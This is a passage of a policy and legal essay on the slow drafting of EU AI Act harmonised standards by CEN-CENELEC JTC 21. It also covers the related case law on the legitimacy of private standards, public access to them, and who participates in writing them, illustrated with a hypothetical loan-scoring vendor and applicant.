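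Without such a standard, the vendor starts from the wording of Article 13. It might arrange its information under the headings of ISO/IEC 12792, add a function that explains each score, and test the display on 30 loan officers. It then has to write down why these steps make the AI system "sufficiently transparent", because Article 17 requires a provider's quality management system to specify how the provider will comply where harmonised standards don't cover the requirements. If the vendor follows EN 18286, its quality management system can be presumed sound, but the authority can still reject its conclusion that the AI system is sufficiently transparent.

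The second vendor's tool may well be better. The first scenario didn't require testing on loan officers, and a vendor that can rely on a presumption of conformity has less reason to do more than the standard requires. But the second vendor can't know in advance whether testing on 30 officers was enough, and another vendor might ask three colleagues and call the display clear. The bank comparing the two products would have to judge for itself which justification to believe.

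## Which route has been faster

The loan vendor that launches a new version in January 2028 will have a transparency standard to follow only if JTC 21 finishes one in time. The committee has already been so slow that the European Parliament and Council changed the law to allow for the delay. This weakens the argument, often made by supporters of standards, that expert committees work faster than legislatures.

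### What counts as fast

The simplest measure of speed is drafting time, from the formal start of a project until the people responsible agree on a text. The time to legal effect is longer, because it runs until a law's duties apply or the Commission cites a European standard. The time to information ends only when somebody, such as a loan officer or a refused applicant, learns something useful about the system.

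These measures can differ by years. The SCHUFA applicant waited more than seven years for a judgment ordering specific reasons, even though the regulation already applied when she asked for her loan. An American lender, by contrast, has 30 days to send its notice.

The comparison also depends on where the timing starts. The time a law takes is normally measured from the Commission's proposal, which leaves out the time officials spent preparing it. For standards under the AI Act, the natural starting point is the Commission's formal request in May 2023, although Hallensleben notes that a draft was available a year earlier.

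### The dated cases

The durations below run from calendar month to calendar month, up to early December 2026.

| Case | Start | Agreed text | Legal effect | Who must receive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, loan-scoring rules | Proposal, April 2021 | July 2024 (39 months) | December 2027 (80 months) | The bank, from December 2027 |
| AI Act, chatbot notices | Proposal, April 2021 | July 2024 (39 months) | August 2026 (64 months) | People using chatbots, from August 2026 |
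| Digital Omnibus on AI | Proposal, November 2025 | July 2026 (8 months) | By August 2026 (9 months at most) | Nobody new in loan scoring |
| IEEE 7001 | Project start, late 2016 | Early 2022 (about 60 months) | None | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| ISO/IEC 12792, taxonomy | Draft for comment, May 2024 | November 2025 (18 months, last stages only) | None | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
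| EN 18286, quality management | Request, May 2023 | July 2026 (38 months) | October 2026 (41 months) | Nobody outside the company, in the main |
| prEN 18229-2, transparency | Request, May 2023 | Not yet (43 months so far) | Not yet | The bank, through Article 13 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives 12 July 2024 as the Act's publication date. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, ETUC reported the following month. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026 as the date the Omnibus was adopted, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. The table uses the Official Journal's dates.

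The Commission first requested the AI Act standards by April 2025, then updated its request to move the deadline to August 2025. JTC 21 missed both deadlines. The first citation, of EN 18286, came 18 months after the original deadline. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, a few days after the standard took legal effect.

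IEEE 7001 took about five years, although no law depended on it and its drafters did not have to satisfy the Commission. The figure for ISO/IEC 12792 looks shorter only because it leaves out the early work and starts from the draft, which the catalogue entry *Information technology* (DIN, 2024) lists as issued on 3 May 2024. Some of the wait after that was unrelated to the content. In November 2025, ETUC described the taxonomy as ready for publication after "important administrative delays".

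### Where the transparency draft stands

At the end of 2025, JTC 21 planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document. It expected to send this document to public enquiry on 23 January 2026, but split it instead. In March, a Serbian catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC series still combined transparency with human oversight. According to Portail Qualité, the separate transparency part was still under development in July.

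The other two parts, on logging and human oversight, are further along. CEN-CENELEC sent the logging draft to enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after its due date. The German enquiry on the human oversight draft opened in August and closed on 7 October.

DIN's project page for the CEN-CENELEC transparency draft, which uses an outdated title, lists an edition date of January 2027 and does not show that an enquiry has opened. The human oversight draft had an edition date of September 2026 and came out on 7 August, about four weeks before that month began. If DIN follows the same timing, the transparency draft should appear around now, in early December 2026. The enquiry would then start more than ten months later than the date JTC 21 was planning for a year ago.

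The enquiry on EN 18286 started on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286*, and the standard took legal effect eleven and a half months later. As a rough estimate, a transparency standard moving at that pace would take effect in the second half of November 2027, about two weeks before the loan-scoring rules apply.

That estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. If CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, they might save several months, since almost five passed between the end of the EN 18286 enquiry and the end of its formal vote. But a negative vote at the enquiry stage, or a Commission finding that the text falls short, would push the date past the start of the rules. CEN currently forecasts 30 May 2027 for the logging standard, but its forecasts can be wrong too. When EN 18286 went to enquiry, CEN expected to publish it at the end of January 2027, which was half a year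 too pessimistic.

### Why drafting has been slow

According to ETUC, Commission representatives at JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen attributed the delays largely to "a shortage of technical expertise". This is surprising because Hallensleben argues for standards on the grounds that committees have the expertise legislators lack.

Both could be right. Around 200 people registered for the Copenhagen meeting, so JTC 21 had no shortage of participants. But few people have the knowledge to write a clause that an assessor can test and that fits the Act, for example on whether a training dataset represents self-employed borrowers well enough. The group drafting the dataset standard was still asking for more contributions that December. Many experts also have to fit this work around other jobs, and JTC 21 was spreading them over more than 40 work items.

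Seeking near-unanimity also takes time. In December 2025, the group on risk management was still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft. Hallensleben says standards experts are used to choosing their own subjects and working at their own pace, but the Commission's request gave them a list and a deadline.

Checking the quality of the drafts caused some of the delay. The Commission found so much to improve in the cybersecurity draft that the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. A less rigorous draft would have been ready sooner, but the Commission might have refused to cite it. The experts also started before the law was final, since the Commission sent its request 14 months before the Act appeared in the Official Journal.

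Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, add that committees usually build on existing international standards, whereas much of what the AI Act needs is new. They interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe, in fields from finance to healthcare. These were start-ups, larger companies and public bodies, and included the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. One of the main problems they identified was unequal participation and influence in the committees, where start-ups and smaller firms often lack the resources to take part.

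Those interviews are weak evidence about the cause of the delay, because Kilian and colleagues chose to interview organisations that would have to apply the standards, not the people writing them. Unequal participation may well explain whose concerns a draft reflects, but it is less clear whether it explains why the draft is late, since each additional participant is another person who has to agree.

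The interviews are more informative about what happens after a standard is published. The organisations needed at least 12 months to implement the standards, but Kilian and colleagues expected them to have only about six under the Act's original dates. The researchers have an interest in the outcome, since Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association, whose members would benefit from later deadlines. Still, a year doesn't seem excessive for a small vendor that may have to redesign its display, retest its product and rewrite its documentation.

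Meanwhile, JTC 21 had published 10 documents by February 2025, according to Kilian and colleagues, and 18 by July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. Over the same period, the number under development rose from 33 to 35. The published documents include a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which the Commission had not requested. The Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC oversees the programme. In September 2025, it postponed new projects unconnected with the request until the requested drafts had been through public enquiry, which in hindsight it could have done two years earlier.

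### The fast track of October 2025

On 14–16 October 2025, the Technical Boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The regular working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments". The same package included the option of skipping the formal vote after a positive enquiry. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026.

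Several committee members objected that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary of the dispute by the law firm CMS. The six drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where consensus was particularly difficult to reach. A small group can finish such a text more quickly, but perhaps only because the people who disagree no longer take part. CMS doesn't name the critics or explain their reasoning in detail. ETUC confirms that some experts raised concerns and says that JTC 21's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of them.

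In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, CEN and CENELEC defended the decision as exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the European organisations that represent groups such as consumers, workers and small firms. The working groups would still see each draft, and anyone with an interest could still comment during the enquiry. If a draft skipped the formal vote, JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, and would start work on that version immediately after publication.

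That last assurance gives the critics a fairly good argument. Suppose the transparency draft lets vendors report a single error rate for all borrowers, and a consumer organisation points out during the enquiry that this hides how often the tool misjudges the self-employed. The national bodies vote in favour anyway, because the rest of the draft is useful and everyone is waiting for it. The comment would be held over until the second edition, while vendors built their products around the first. The Commission could still refuse to cite the defective clause, but it has been pressing for speed and supported the boards' decision.

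A faulty first edition of a standard might still be better than none, provided the second follows soon. It would at least require vendors to report some error rate in a fixed place. But vendors who had just paid to implement the first edition would have little reason to want a stricter one, and many of the experts who have to agree on the second edition work for such companies.

The boards will miss their target for a transparency standard, because a draft that is only now reaching enquiry can't become a standard by the end of December 2026. EN 18286 arrived in time, but the fast track probably did little to speed it up. Its working group had unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began their meeting, and the text later went through a formal vote. Nobody can say how late the other drafts would have been without the measures.

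The Commission has since proposed changes to the European standardisation system as a whole. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the October 2026 proposals are meant to make the system faster and give smaller companies more representation. JTC 21's experience suggests that these aims can conflict unless smaller companies also get money and staff time to take part.

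### How late standards delayed the law

Under the original AI Act, the high-risk rules would have applied to listed uses such as loan scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a broad delay. Six days earlier, the law firm CMS had told its clients that calls to "stop the clock" might grow but that there was no firm sign of a broad delay.

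Its proposal would have delayed the high-risk rules until harmonised standards and other support were available. This would have given companies that send experts to JTC 21 an incentive to prolong the discussion, because doing so could have postponed their own legal duties. There is no evidence that any company planned to do this.

The rules now have fixed start dates. The European Parliament gives these as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, delays of 16 and 12 months. The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal nine days before the loan-scoring rules would have started to apply.

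Another reason, according to the European Union regulation, was that member states were late in setting up the authorities and conformity assessment arrangements that the Act requires. Together with the missing standards, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Even if JTC 21 had delivered all the standards in April 2025, some countries might not have been ready to enforce the rules. But a vendor of loan-scoring software assesses its own product, so it depended less on those national arrangements than on knowing what "sufficiently transparent" means.

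The postponement can affect applicants even after the rules take effect. The rules generally exempt tools already on the market, so vendors have 16 more months to sell tools that may never have to meet Article 13.

The postponement may also fail to give vendors the preparation time they said they needed. To allow 12 months before December 2027, the Commission would have had to cite a transparency standard by 2 December 2026, and that date has passed. Even if skipping the formal vote brings the standard into effect in July 2027, vendors will have about five months, slightly less than the six that Kilian and colleagues considered too short. Many will presumably start from the enquiry draft, but they then risk building a display that doesn't meet the final version or that the Commission rejects.

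A second postponement is now tempting because both legislators and the companies that might ask for one know that it can pass in eight months.

### Whether standards are quicker than laws

The cases with known dates give little support to Hallensleben's claim that standardisation is often somewhat faster than regulation. The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, took 38 months from request to agreed text, and the Act itself took 39 months from proposal to publication. The standard mainly supports one of the Act's 113 articles, while the whole Act needed the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council.

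A fairer comparison might count the committee's time from July 2024, when the experts first knew what the law required. From that date, EN 18286 took 24 months to reach an agreed text and 27 to take legal effect, which is clearly faster than the Act. But the transparency draft is still not a standard 29 months after that date.

IEEE 7001 also doesn't support the claim that standards are faster. It took about 20 months longer than the EU's AI Act, even though its drafters could choose their own scope and had no legislative text to follow. Standards on simpler subjects may appear much faster. Kilian and colleagues counted 34 published documents from the ISO/IEC committee on AI in February 2025, and there were 44 by July 2026, but these counts measure how often the committee finishes a document, not how long each one took.

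The Digital Omnibus took eight months, but this doesn't show that Parliament and the Council could write detailed rules on loan-scoring displays as quickly. The regulation mostly adjusted an existing law, and its best-known provisions gave companies more time, which made it easier to pass than new duties would have been. It also had a fixed deadline.

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act and amended it before the first standard written for it took legal effect. This weakens the argument that standards are much easier to revise than laws. JTC 21 may prove quick to revise its standards, but it has not yet had the chance.

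Legislation has been faster at getting information to people. National authorities and the Commission began enforcing new transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot took effect without a harmonised standard, because companies can work out how to write such a notice themselves. The duty to mark AI-generated content has applied since 2 December 2026 to systems on the market before August. The Commission supported this duty with a code of practice, which it could organise faster than a standard.

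The loan-scoring rules have been slower because the EU carried out legislation and standard-setting one after the other. Legislators took 39 months to agree that the system must be "sufficiently transparent", then postponed the duty, partly because experts hadn't finished explaining how to comply. The bank will be entitled to the vendor's information 80 months after the Commission proposed the law. If legislators had written the simplest items into the Act in full, such as the format for reporting error rates, vendors could have started supplying those in August 2026 while JTC 21 debated the rest.

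## Who answers for a standard that has legal effect

Suppose JTC 21's finished transparency standard requires scoring tools to display the two factors that lowered a score most. The Commission cites the standard, and most vendors design their displays to match. An applicant falls 40 points short of the bank's cutoff. Three items in her file lowered her score, and the smallest, which lowered it by 45 points, is a debt she paid off years ago. The loan officer's screen doesn't show that debt, so nobody corrects the error.

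She might reasonably ask who decided that two factors were enough. The European Parliament and the Council required only that the system be "sufficiently transparent". The Commission only cited the clause. The experts in JTC 21 wrote it, but they hold no public office and their document is officially voluntary.

The EU treaties let the Parliament and the Council make laws and authorise the Commission to fill in details. CEN and CENELEC are private associations with no such role under the treaties, yet their standards can determine in practice whether a product complies with the law. In a letter of September 2025, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that following a harmonised standard can be a company's only practical way to demonstrate compliance.

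### The scrap metal case

EU law has limited the delegation of public power since a dispute over scrap metal in the 1950s. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had a scheme to even out scrap prices. Its executive, the High Authority, delegated the running of the scheme to two bodies in Brussels set up under Belgian private law. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested its levy, and in 1958 the Court of Justice annulled the decision demanding payment.

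The Court's reasoning became known as the Meroni doctrine. An institution can't hand over more power than it has, and it can't use delegation to escape duties such as giving reasons and submitting to judicial review. It may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can check their use against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because the outside body would then make policy in its place.

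The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator ban short selling in emergencies. The legislation closely defined the conditions for a ban, and courts could review each ban. But the regulator is a public agency that the EU legislature created, so the ruling offers limited help to private associations.

Whether the doctrine covers harmonised standards is disputed, and the Court has not ruled on it directly. One defence is that nobody has delegated any power. CEN was writing standards long before the AI Act, vendors are free to ignore them, and their legal effect comes from the Commission's decision to cite them. This defence seems weaker for the AI Act than for older product laws, because the Act lets the Commission write common specifications that carry the same presumption of conformity. A committee whose standard makes those specifications unnecessary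 is therefore doing a job that the legislature also gave to a public institution.

Another defence is that the delegation exists but is controlled. Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona took roughly this view in the James Elliott case in 2016, pointing to the Commission's role before and after the drafting. Whether this defence succeeds depends on how much discretion the committee has. A clause requiring the log to record the software version would probably pass the Meroni test. The two-factor clause is more doubtful because it determines how much an applicant can find out. According to the Ombudsman's letter, CEN and CENELEC must address "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" about protecting safety and fundamental rights. The letter doesn't mention Meroni, but the doctrine restricts that kind of discretion.

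### A cracked building in Dublin

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. Cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings, and the builder spent more than EUR 1.5 million on repairs. It blamed pyrite in the stone, a mineral that can swell, and sued the supplier under Irish sales law. The parties disagreed over whether the stone met a harmonised standard for construction aggregates, and the Irish Supreme Court referred questions to the Court of Justice.

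The Court of Justice first had to establish that it could interpret the standard, since it interprets EU law and a private association had written this text. In October 2016 it held that the standard was part of EU law, because the standard determined whether a product qualified for the legal presumption. The Court added that the directive's essential requirements strictly governed the standard, and that the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work.

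The judgment therefore treats public control as a reason a private text can count as EU law, but it doesn't closely examine how good that control was. If the Commission controls the content closely, it shares responsibility for what the standard requires, while looser control makes the arrangement look more like the delegation that Meroni prohibits.

The standard helped the supplier less than it had hoped, because the Court held that the presumption did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the stone was fit for purpose under the sales contract. The same reasoning would probably apply to loan scoring. If the bank sues the vendor because the tool's explanations are useless to its loan officers, the vendor can't win simply by showing that it followed a cited standard, although the presumption does help the vendor against the authorities enforcing the AI Act.

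### Cigarettes and a standard behind a paywall

In 2018, the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, asked the country's food and product safety authority to check filter cigarettes against the EU's limits for tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. The authority refused, and the foundation went to court. An EU directive set the limits and prescribed ISO methods for measuring emissions. The foundation objected that the test machines leave the ventilation holes in the filter open, although smokers partly cover them with their fingers and lips. The machine therefore draws in more fresh air than a smoker does and records lower emissions.

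The directive made ISO's methods compulsory, unlike harmonised standards, which a manufacturer can choose to ignore. But the EU had not published the methods in its Official Journal, and readers normally had to buy them. In February 2022, the Court of Justice upheld the directive's reference to the ISO methods. It held that the EU could enforce them against companies that had access to the official text through their national standards bodies, but not against the public at large while they remained unpublished.

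The foundation also complained that the tobacco industry had taken part in ISO's work. The Court found that this alone did not invalidate the directive, even though an international treaty requires governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests. Critics of JTC 21 will therefore need a stronger legal argument than the number of company experts taking part.

The Rotterdam court then ruled that the ISO method could not be enforced against the foundation and did not satisfy the directive. According to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), the public authorities were on the same side as Philip Morris and several other tobacco companies on appeal. The appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether it mattered that the foundation had in fact been able to read the standards.

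The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in April that people in the foundation's position must have access to the standards that is "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory" (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). When EU legislation protects interests such as health by imposing obligations that refer to international standards, the EU must pay for that access. But because the foundation had seen the official text, it could not rely on a different measuring method to get cigarettes withdrawn.

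The foundation won free access to the rule, but the rule still applied. Reading a standard lets people check whether a product complies, but it doesn't give them a say in whether the test measures the right thing. Similarly, the loan applicant could read the two-factor clause and confirm that the vendor had followed it, but the old debt would still be missing from the screen.

### Toys, nickel and the price of the law

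Two campaigning organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, raised the same issue about standards that are formally voluntary. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for constitutional lawyers, they asked the Commission in 2018 for four harmonised standards supporting EU legislation on toy safety and chemicals. The Commission refused, arguing that the standards organisations held the copyright and that no overriding public interest justified disclosure. The EU's General Court agreed in 2021.

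The Court of Justice reversed this on 5 March 2024. It started from the holding in James Elliott that cited standards are part of EU law, and reasoned that under the rule of law people must be able to find out what the law requires. For example, someone buying a toy can't check whether it meets the safety rules without seeing the standard. The Court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure, despite the commercial interests of the standards organisations.

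The Court did not decide whether standards can be protected by copyright. *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (Euronews, 2024) reports that CEN and CENELEC maintained that their copyright was intact and that people who obtained a document might still not be allowed to copy or reuse it. The applicants' lawyers, by contrast, thought the ruling would require "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", because national bodies could hardly keep selling what the Commission had to give away. CEN and CENELEC (2026) repeated their position after the second cigarette judgment, stressing that the Court had again left copyright protection untouched.

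The reset has not happened yet, but the financial problem is real. *Is it really all about the money*, an academic article on the ruling, reports that scholars welcomed the decision but predicts profound consequences for European standards organisations, which fund their work through sales. The EU could replace lost income from its budget, and the second cigarette judgment suggests that it sometimes must. Standards bodies would then depend less on customers and more on the Commission, which might make them easier to hold to account but less independent.

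For the AI Act, the ruling currently matters most for EN 18286, the quality management standard, because the Commission has already cited it. Anyone in the EU should be able to request a free copy from the Commission. The ruling should also cover the transparency standard, but only once the Commission cites it. The public enquiry will be over by then, so the applicant will gain the right to read the two-factor clause for free only when it is too late to comment on it.

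### The lawsuit by ISO and IEC

After the 2024 ruling, the Commission began releasing international standards too. ISO and IEC sued it in December 2024, as MLex's *EU Commission taken to court over disclosure of international standards* (2025) reports. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026.

According to *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), ISO and IEC complain that the Commission failed to consult them before disclosure. They also argue that the Commission never assessed whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosing international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones, or whether disclosure would harm international relations.

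The distinction between international and harmonised standards could matter a great deal for AI, because JTC 21 builds on ISO and IEC documents. Its draft on logging, for example, incorporates requirements from ISO/IEC 24970. If the Commission cited the European standard and had to release it, but ISO and IEC could keep the underlying document behind a paywall, an applicant who wanted to know what the vendor must record would still have to buy the ISO/IEC document that the free text refers to.

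The second cigarette judgment weakens the claim that international standards deserve different treatment, since it concerned ISO's own texts. It doesn't settle the lawsuit, though, because the tobacco directive made ISO's methods compulsory, whereas following a harmonised AI standard is optional. ISO and IEC could also win on the consultation point alone, in which case the Commission might only have to consult them and decide again.

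### What the Commission accepts responsibility for

In December 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, asked the European Commission whether the AI standards were under adequate democratic control. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) stressed that transparency is a key principle for standards organisations. But it also said the Commission was "not responsible for the content" they produce or for how they produce it, a statement the Ombudsman later found hard to reconcile with the case law.

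The European Commission took a more careful position in its reply to the European Ombudsman, dated 12 February 2026 according to the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission now accepts "detailed monitoring" as its responsibility and recognises that it has a central role before, during and after drafting. As part of that monitoring, CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months on their progress and on who has been able to take part.

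The Commission also described changes it had made since James Elliott. It revised its template for requests, wrote guidance for the officials who verify standards, and moved its citations from the Official Journal's series for notices to the series for legislation. The last change means that the Commission now adopts a formal decision that a court can review.

But it still leaves the technical content to the standards organisations, describing standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. This restraint makes sense. If officials in Brussels could rewrite any clause, they might change a test to suit a political priority, and experts would have little reason to spend years reaching a consensus that those officials could overrule.

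The Commission's restraint is less convincing as an excuse for a vague request. The Commission may not be allowed to draft the clause on factors, but it writes the request and could have asked for a method of showing that an explanation includes every factor that would have changed the result. Instead, the request it gave JTC 21 has two sentences on transparency. If the committee then makes a choice that belongs to public authorities, the Commission is partly responsible because it left that choice open.

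The Commission argues that a standard has legal effect only once it is cited, so drafts, agendas and minutes aren't part of EU law and the 2024 ruling doesn't apply to them. Because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, it believes it must refuse unless there is some other overriding public interest.

Corporate Europe Observatory commissioned a legal paper arguing that the rule of law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights require openness while standards are being written. The EU's treatment of ordinary legislation gives this argument some support. In 2018, the General Court ruled against the European Parliament for withholding negotiation documents on an unfinished law. Like draft standards, those documents had no legal effect, but citizens needed them to follow how the law was made. The comparison isn't perfect, because a harmonised standard is not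 formally a legislative act and standards bodies, unlike Parliament, sell their drafts.

The Ombudsman pointed out in April 2026 that the Court of Justice had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission is therefore applying its own interpretation on an unsettled question. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the inquiry ended in November with no finding of maladministration but with suggestions for more openness.

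### What the planned revision would change

The Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation in October 2026. The proposal would repeal Regulation 1025/2012 entirely, according to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a copy of the Dutch government's summary for its parliament. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) attributes the revision partly to uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and limited access to them. Adach works for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology and welcomes the proposal.

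The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can fall back on common specifications. It would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the system, let other standards organisations contribute, and let companies use interim outputs to support their claims of conformity.

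These changes would give the Commission more alternatives when a committee is late, and so more influence over it. They would also mean that more private texts could affect whether a product is lawful. An interim output could help the loan vendor, which might otherwise have nothing to follow in January 2028. But if such a text had legal effect, the Commission's own argument would make it part of EU law, and the public should be able to read it for free. Whether it deserved that effect would depend on how thoroughly someone outside the drafting group had reviewed it.

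Adach also lists a Chief Standardisation Officer, a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation, and new requirements on transparency and inclusivity. A named officer could give complainants someone to approach, but that wouldn't in itself give them a right to a remedy. On 3 December 2026, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, written with two other business associations, welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small and medium-sized companies.

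Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text. JTC 21 will therefore probably finish the transparency standard under the 2012 rules, and the revision would matter more for its second edition.

### Where the applicant can take her complaint

How much public control helps the applicant depends on what is wrong with the two-factor display.

| Problem | Who can fix it | What she can do |
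|---|---|---|
| The vendor didn't follow the clause | The market surveillance authority | File a complaint |
| The clause falls short of the AI Act | The Commission, or the EU courts | Persuade a government or Parliament to object, or raise the point in a national lawsuit |
| The clause is lawful but tells her too little | JTC 21, or the Commission through a new request | Comment through her national standards body when a new draft comes out |
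| "Sufficiently transparent" is too vague | Parliament and the Council | Vote, or lobby her representatives |

Challenging a clause in a standard through a national lawsuit is slow and uncertain. The challenger would need a case in which the standard mattered, and would then have to persuade a judge to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Court can interpret a standard, as it did in James Elliott. It is less clear whether it would strike down the clause itself, so the challenger's lawyer would more likely contest the Commission's decision to cite the standard. Going directly to the EU courts would be harder still, since individuals must usually show that a decision concerns them directly and individually.

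Public control is weakest in the third row. A clause can comply with the Act, pass the Commission's checklist and still reflect a choice that many applicants would reject. The Commission considers itself barred from changing that choice on technical grounds, and a court would have no obvious reason to change it. Free access would let applicants see the choice, but only after the vote.

Public control thus gives a harmonised standard mostly legal legitimacy. Elected legislators set the aim, a public institution checks the standard against it, and judges can interpret the text. That is probably enough for a clause on log formats, where most people want a competent answer and don't much mind who gives it. But a clause that decides which reasons a refused applicant gets to see also needs support from the people it affects, or from someone they can vote out. The Commission can't supply that support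 by approving the standard afterwards.

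## Who writes the standards and who can watch them do it

An applicant who objects to the two-factor limit might first ask who proposed it. A vendor's employee may have argued that loan officers ignore longer lists, or a consumer expert may have argued unsuccessfully for five factors. The drafting group's minutes might show this, but she can't read them, and CEN and CENELEC don't publish participants' names or employers.

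### How someone gets into the room

Experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany. An employee of the loan vendor who wanted to help write the transparency standard would first join that body's committee on AI. The body could then appoint the employee to one of the JTC 21 working groups that draft the standards. Only the national bodies vote, so an expert can spend two years on a clause without having a personal vote on it. People who never attended a drafting meeting help decide how their country votes.

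The whole committee also meets in plenary. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025) reports that more than 160 people took part in the four-day meeting in Stavanger, Norway, in May 2025, some of them online. They included delegates from the national bodies, observers from Canada and Japan, representatives of professional and civil society organisations, and Commission officials, who stressed that they needed the standards urgently.

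National bodies set their own participation fees, but for most organisations the larger cost is probably working time. Suppose a consumer group assigns half the time of an employee who costs EUR 80,000 a year to JTC 21. Between the Commission's request in May 2023 and December 2026, it would have spent about EUR 143,000, excluding travel to meetings in places such as Stavanger. A software company may earn the money back, because a standard that fits its product saves it a redesign. The consumer group gets no such return, since the refused applicants who would benefit from its work don't pay for it and mostly will never hear of it.

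### Four organisations with public funding

The EU tries to correct this imbalance by funding four organisations that represent weaker interests in standardisation. The European Commission reported their average annual grants in its reply to the Ombudsman. These grants cover standardisation in every field, not just AI.

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
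|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | EUR 1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | EUR 1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | The environment | EUR 833,000 | Seems to follow the work without joining the technical discussions |
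| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | EUR 366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The four organisations together receive about EUR 4.2 million a year. At EUR 80,000 per person, ETUC's grant would pay for four or five people to cover every standard that affects European workers, from protective gloves to hiring software. An official evaluation in June 2025 found that EU funding mostly offsets the organisations' costs. But the Commission also acknowledges that they struggle with how long and expensive the process is and with how standards bodies run it, and that patchy participation at national level weakens them at European level.

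The national level matters because only national standards bodies can vote on a standard, and none of the four organisations is one. ANEC might persuade a working group to require three factors and then lose the vote because the national bodies, some of which may have no consumer experts on their committees, prefer two.

Leading a working group gives an organisation some influence, and SBS leads the group that produced EN 18286, the cited standard on quality management. But SBS represents small businesses, so on the two-factor clause it would naturally represent the small vendor, who would like a cheap display, rather than the applicant.

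Some other civil society groups also take an active part, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes letting the Commission name additional civil society organisations in each standardisation request, which would give them free, direct access to the work. For the transparency standard, the Commission could have named a debt advice charity, whose staff read refusal letters every day. BEUC also wants the publicly supported organisations to have the right to chair a technical committee.

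### Two counts of one committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that later complained to the Ombudsman, published a breakdown of 143 JTC 21 participants by employer. It found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies, while 16% were academics and 9%, or about 13 people, came from civil society.

In March 2025, the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent a questionnaire asking about nationality, gender and the interests people represented. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" account for more than half of the experts.

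Both findings could be true of the same people, even though they look contradictory, because the result depends on how one classifies consultants. A committee of 100 experts might have 40 company employees, 15 consultants, 16 academics, 9 people from civil society and 20 from public authorities. Grouping the consultants with the companies gives business 55% of the seats. If the consultants describe themselves as independent in a questionnaire, the results will put 60% of the seats outside industry.

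Both methods have weaknesses. The committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, so Corporate Europe Observatory had to identify employers some other way and may have misclassified a few. The questionnaire relied on self-reporting and covered only those who answered. Civil society representatives may be more willing than engineers to fill in a diversity survey, which would inflate their share. The Commission gave the Ombudsman neither a response rate nor separate figures for the four categories, and the full results are on the committee's closed platform, where outsiders can't check them. The questionnaire is therefore rather weak evidence that industry doesn't dominate.

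The two counts may not cover the same people either. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 committee members, while the questionnaire was about the working groups. Neither covers everyone on the national committees, which shape the votes.

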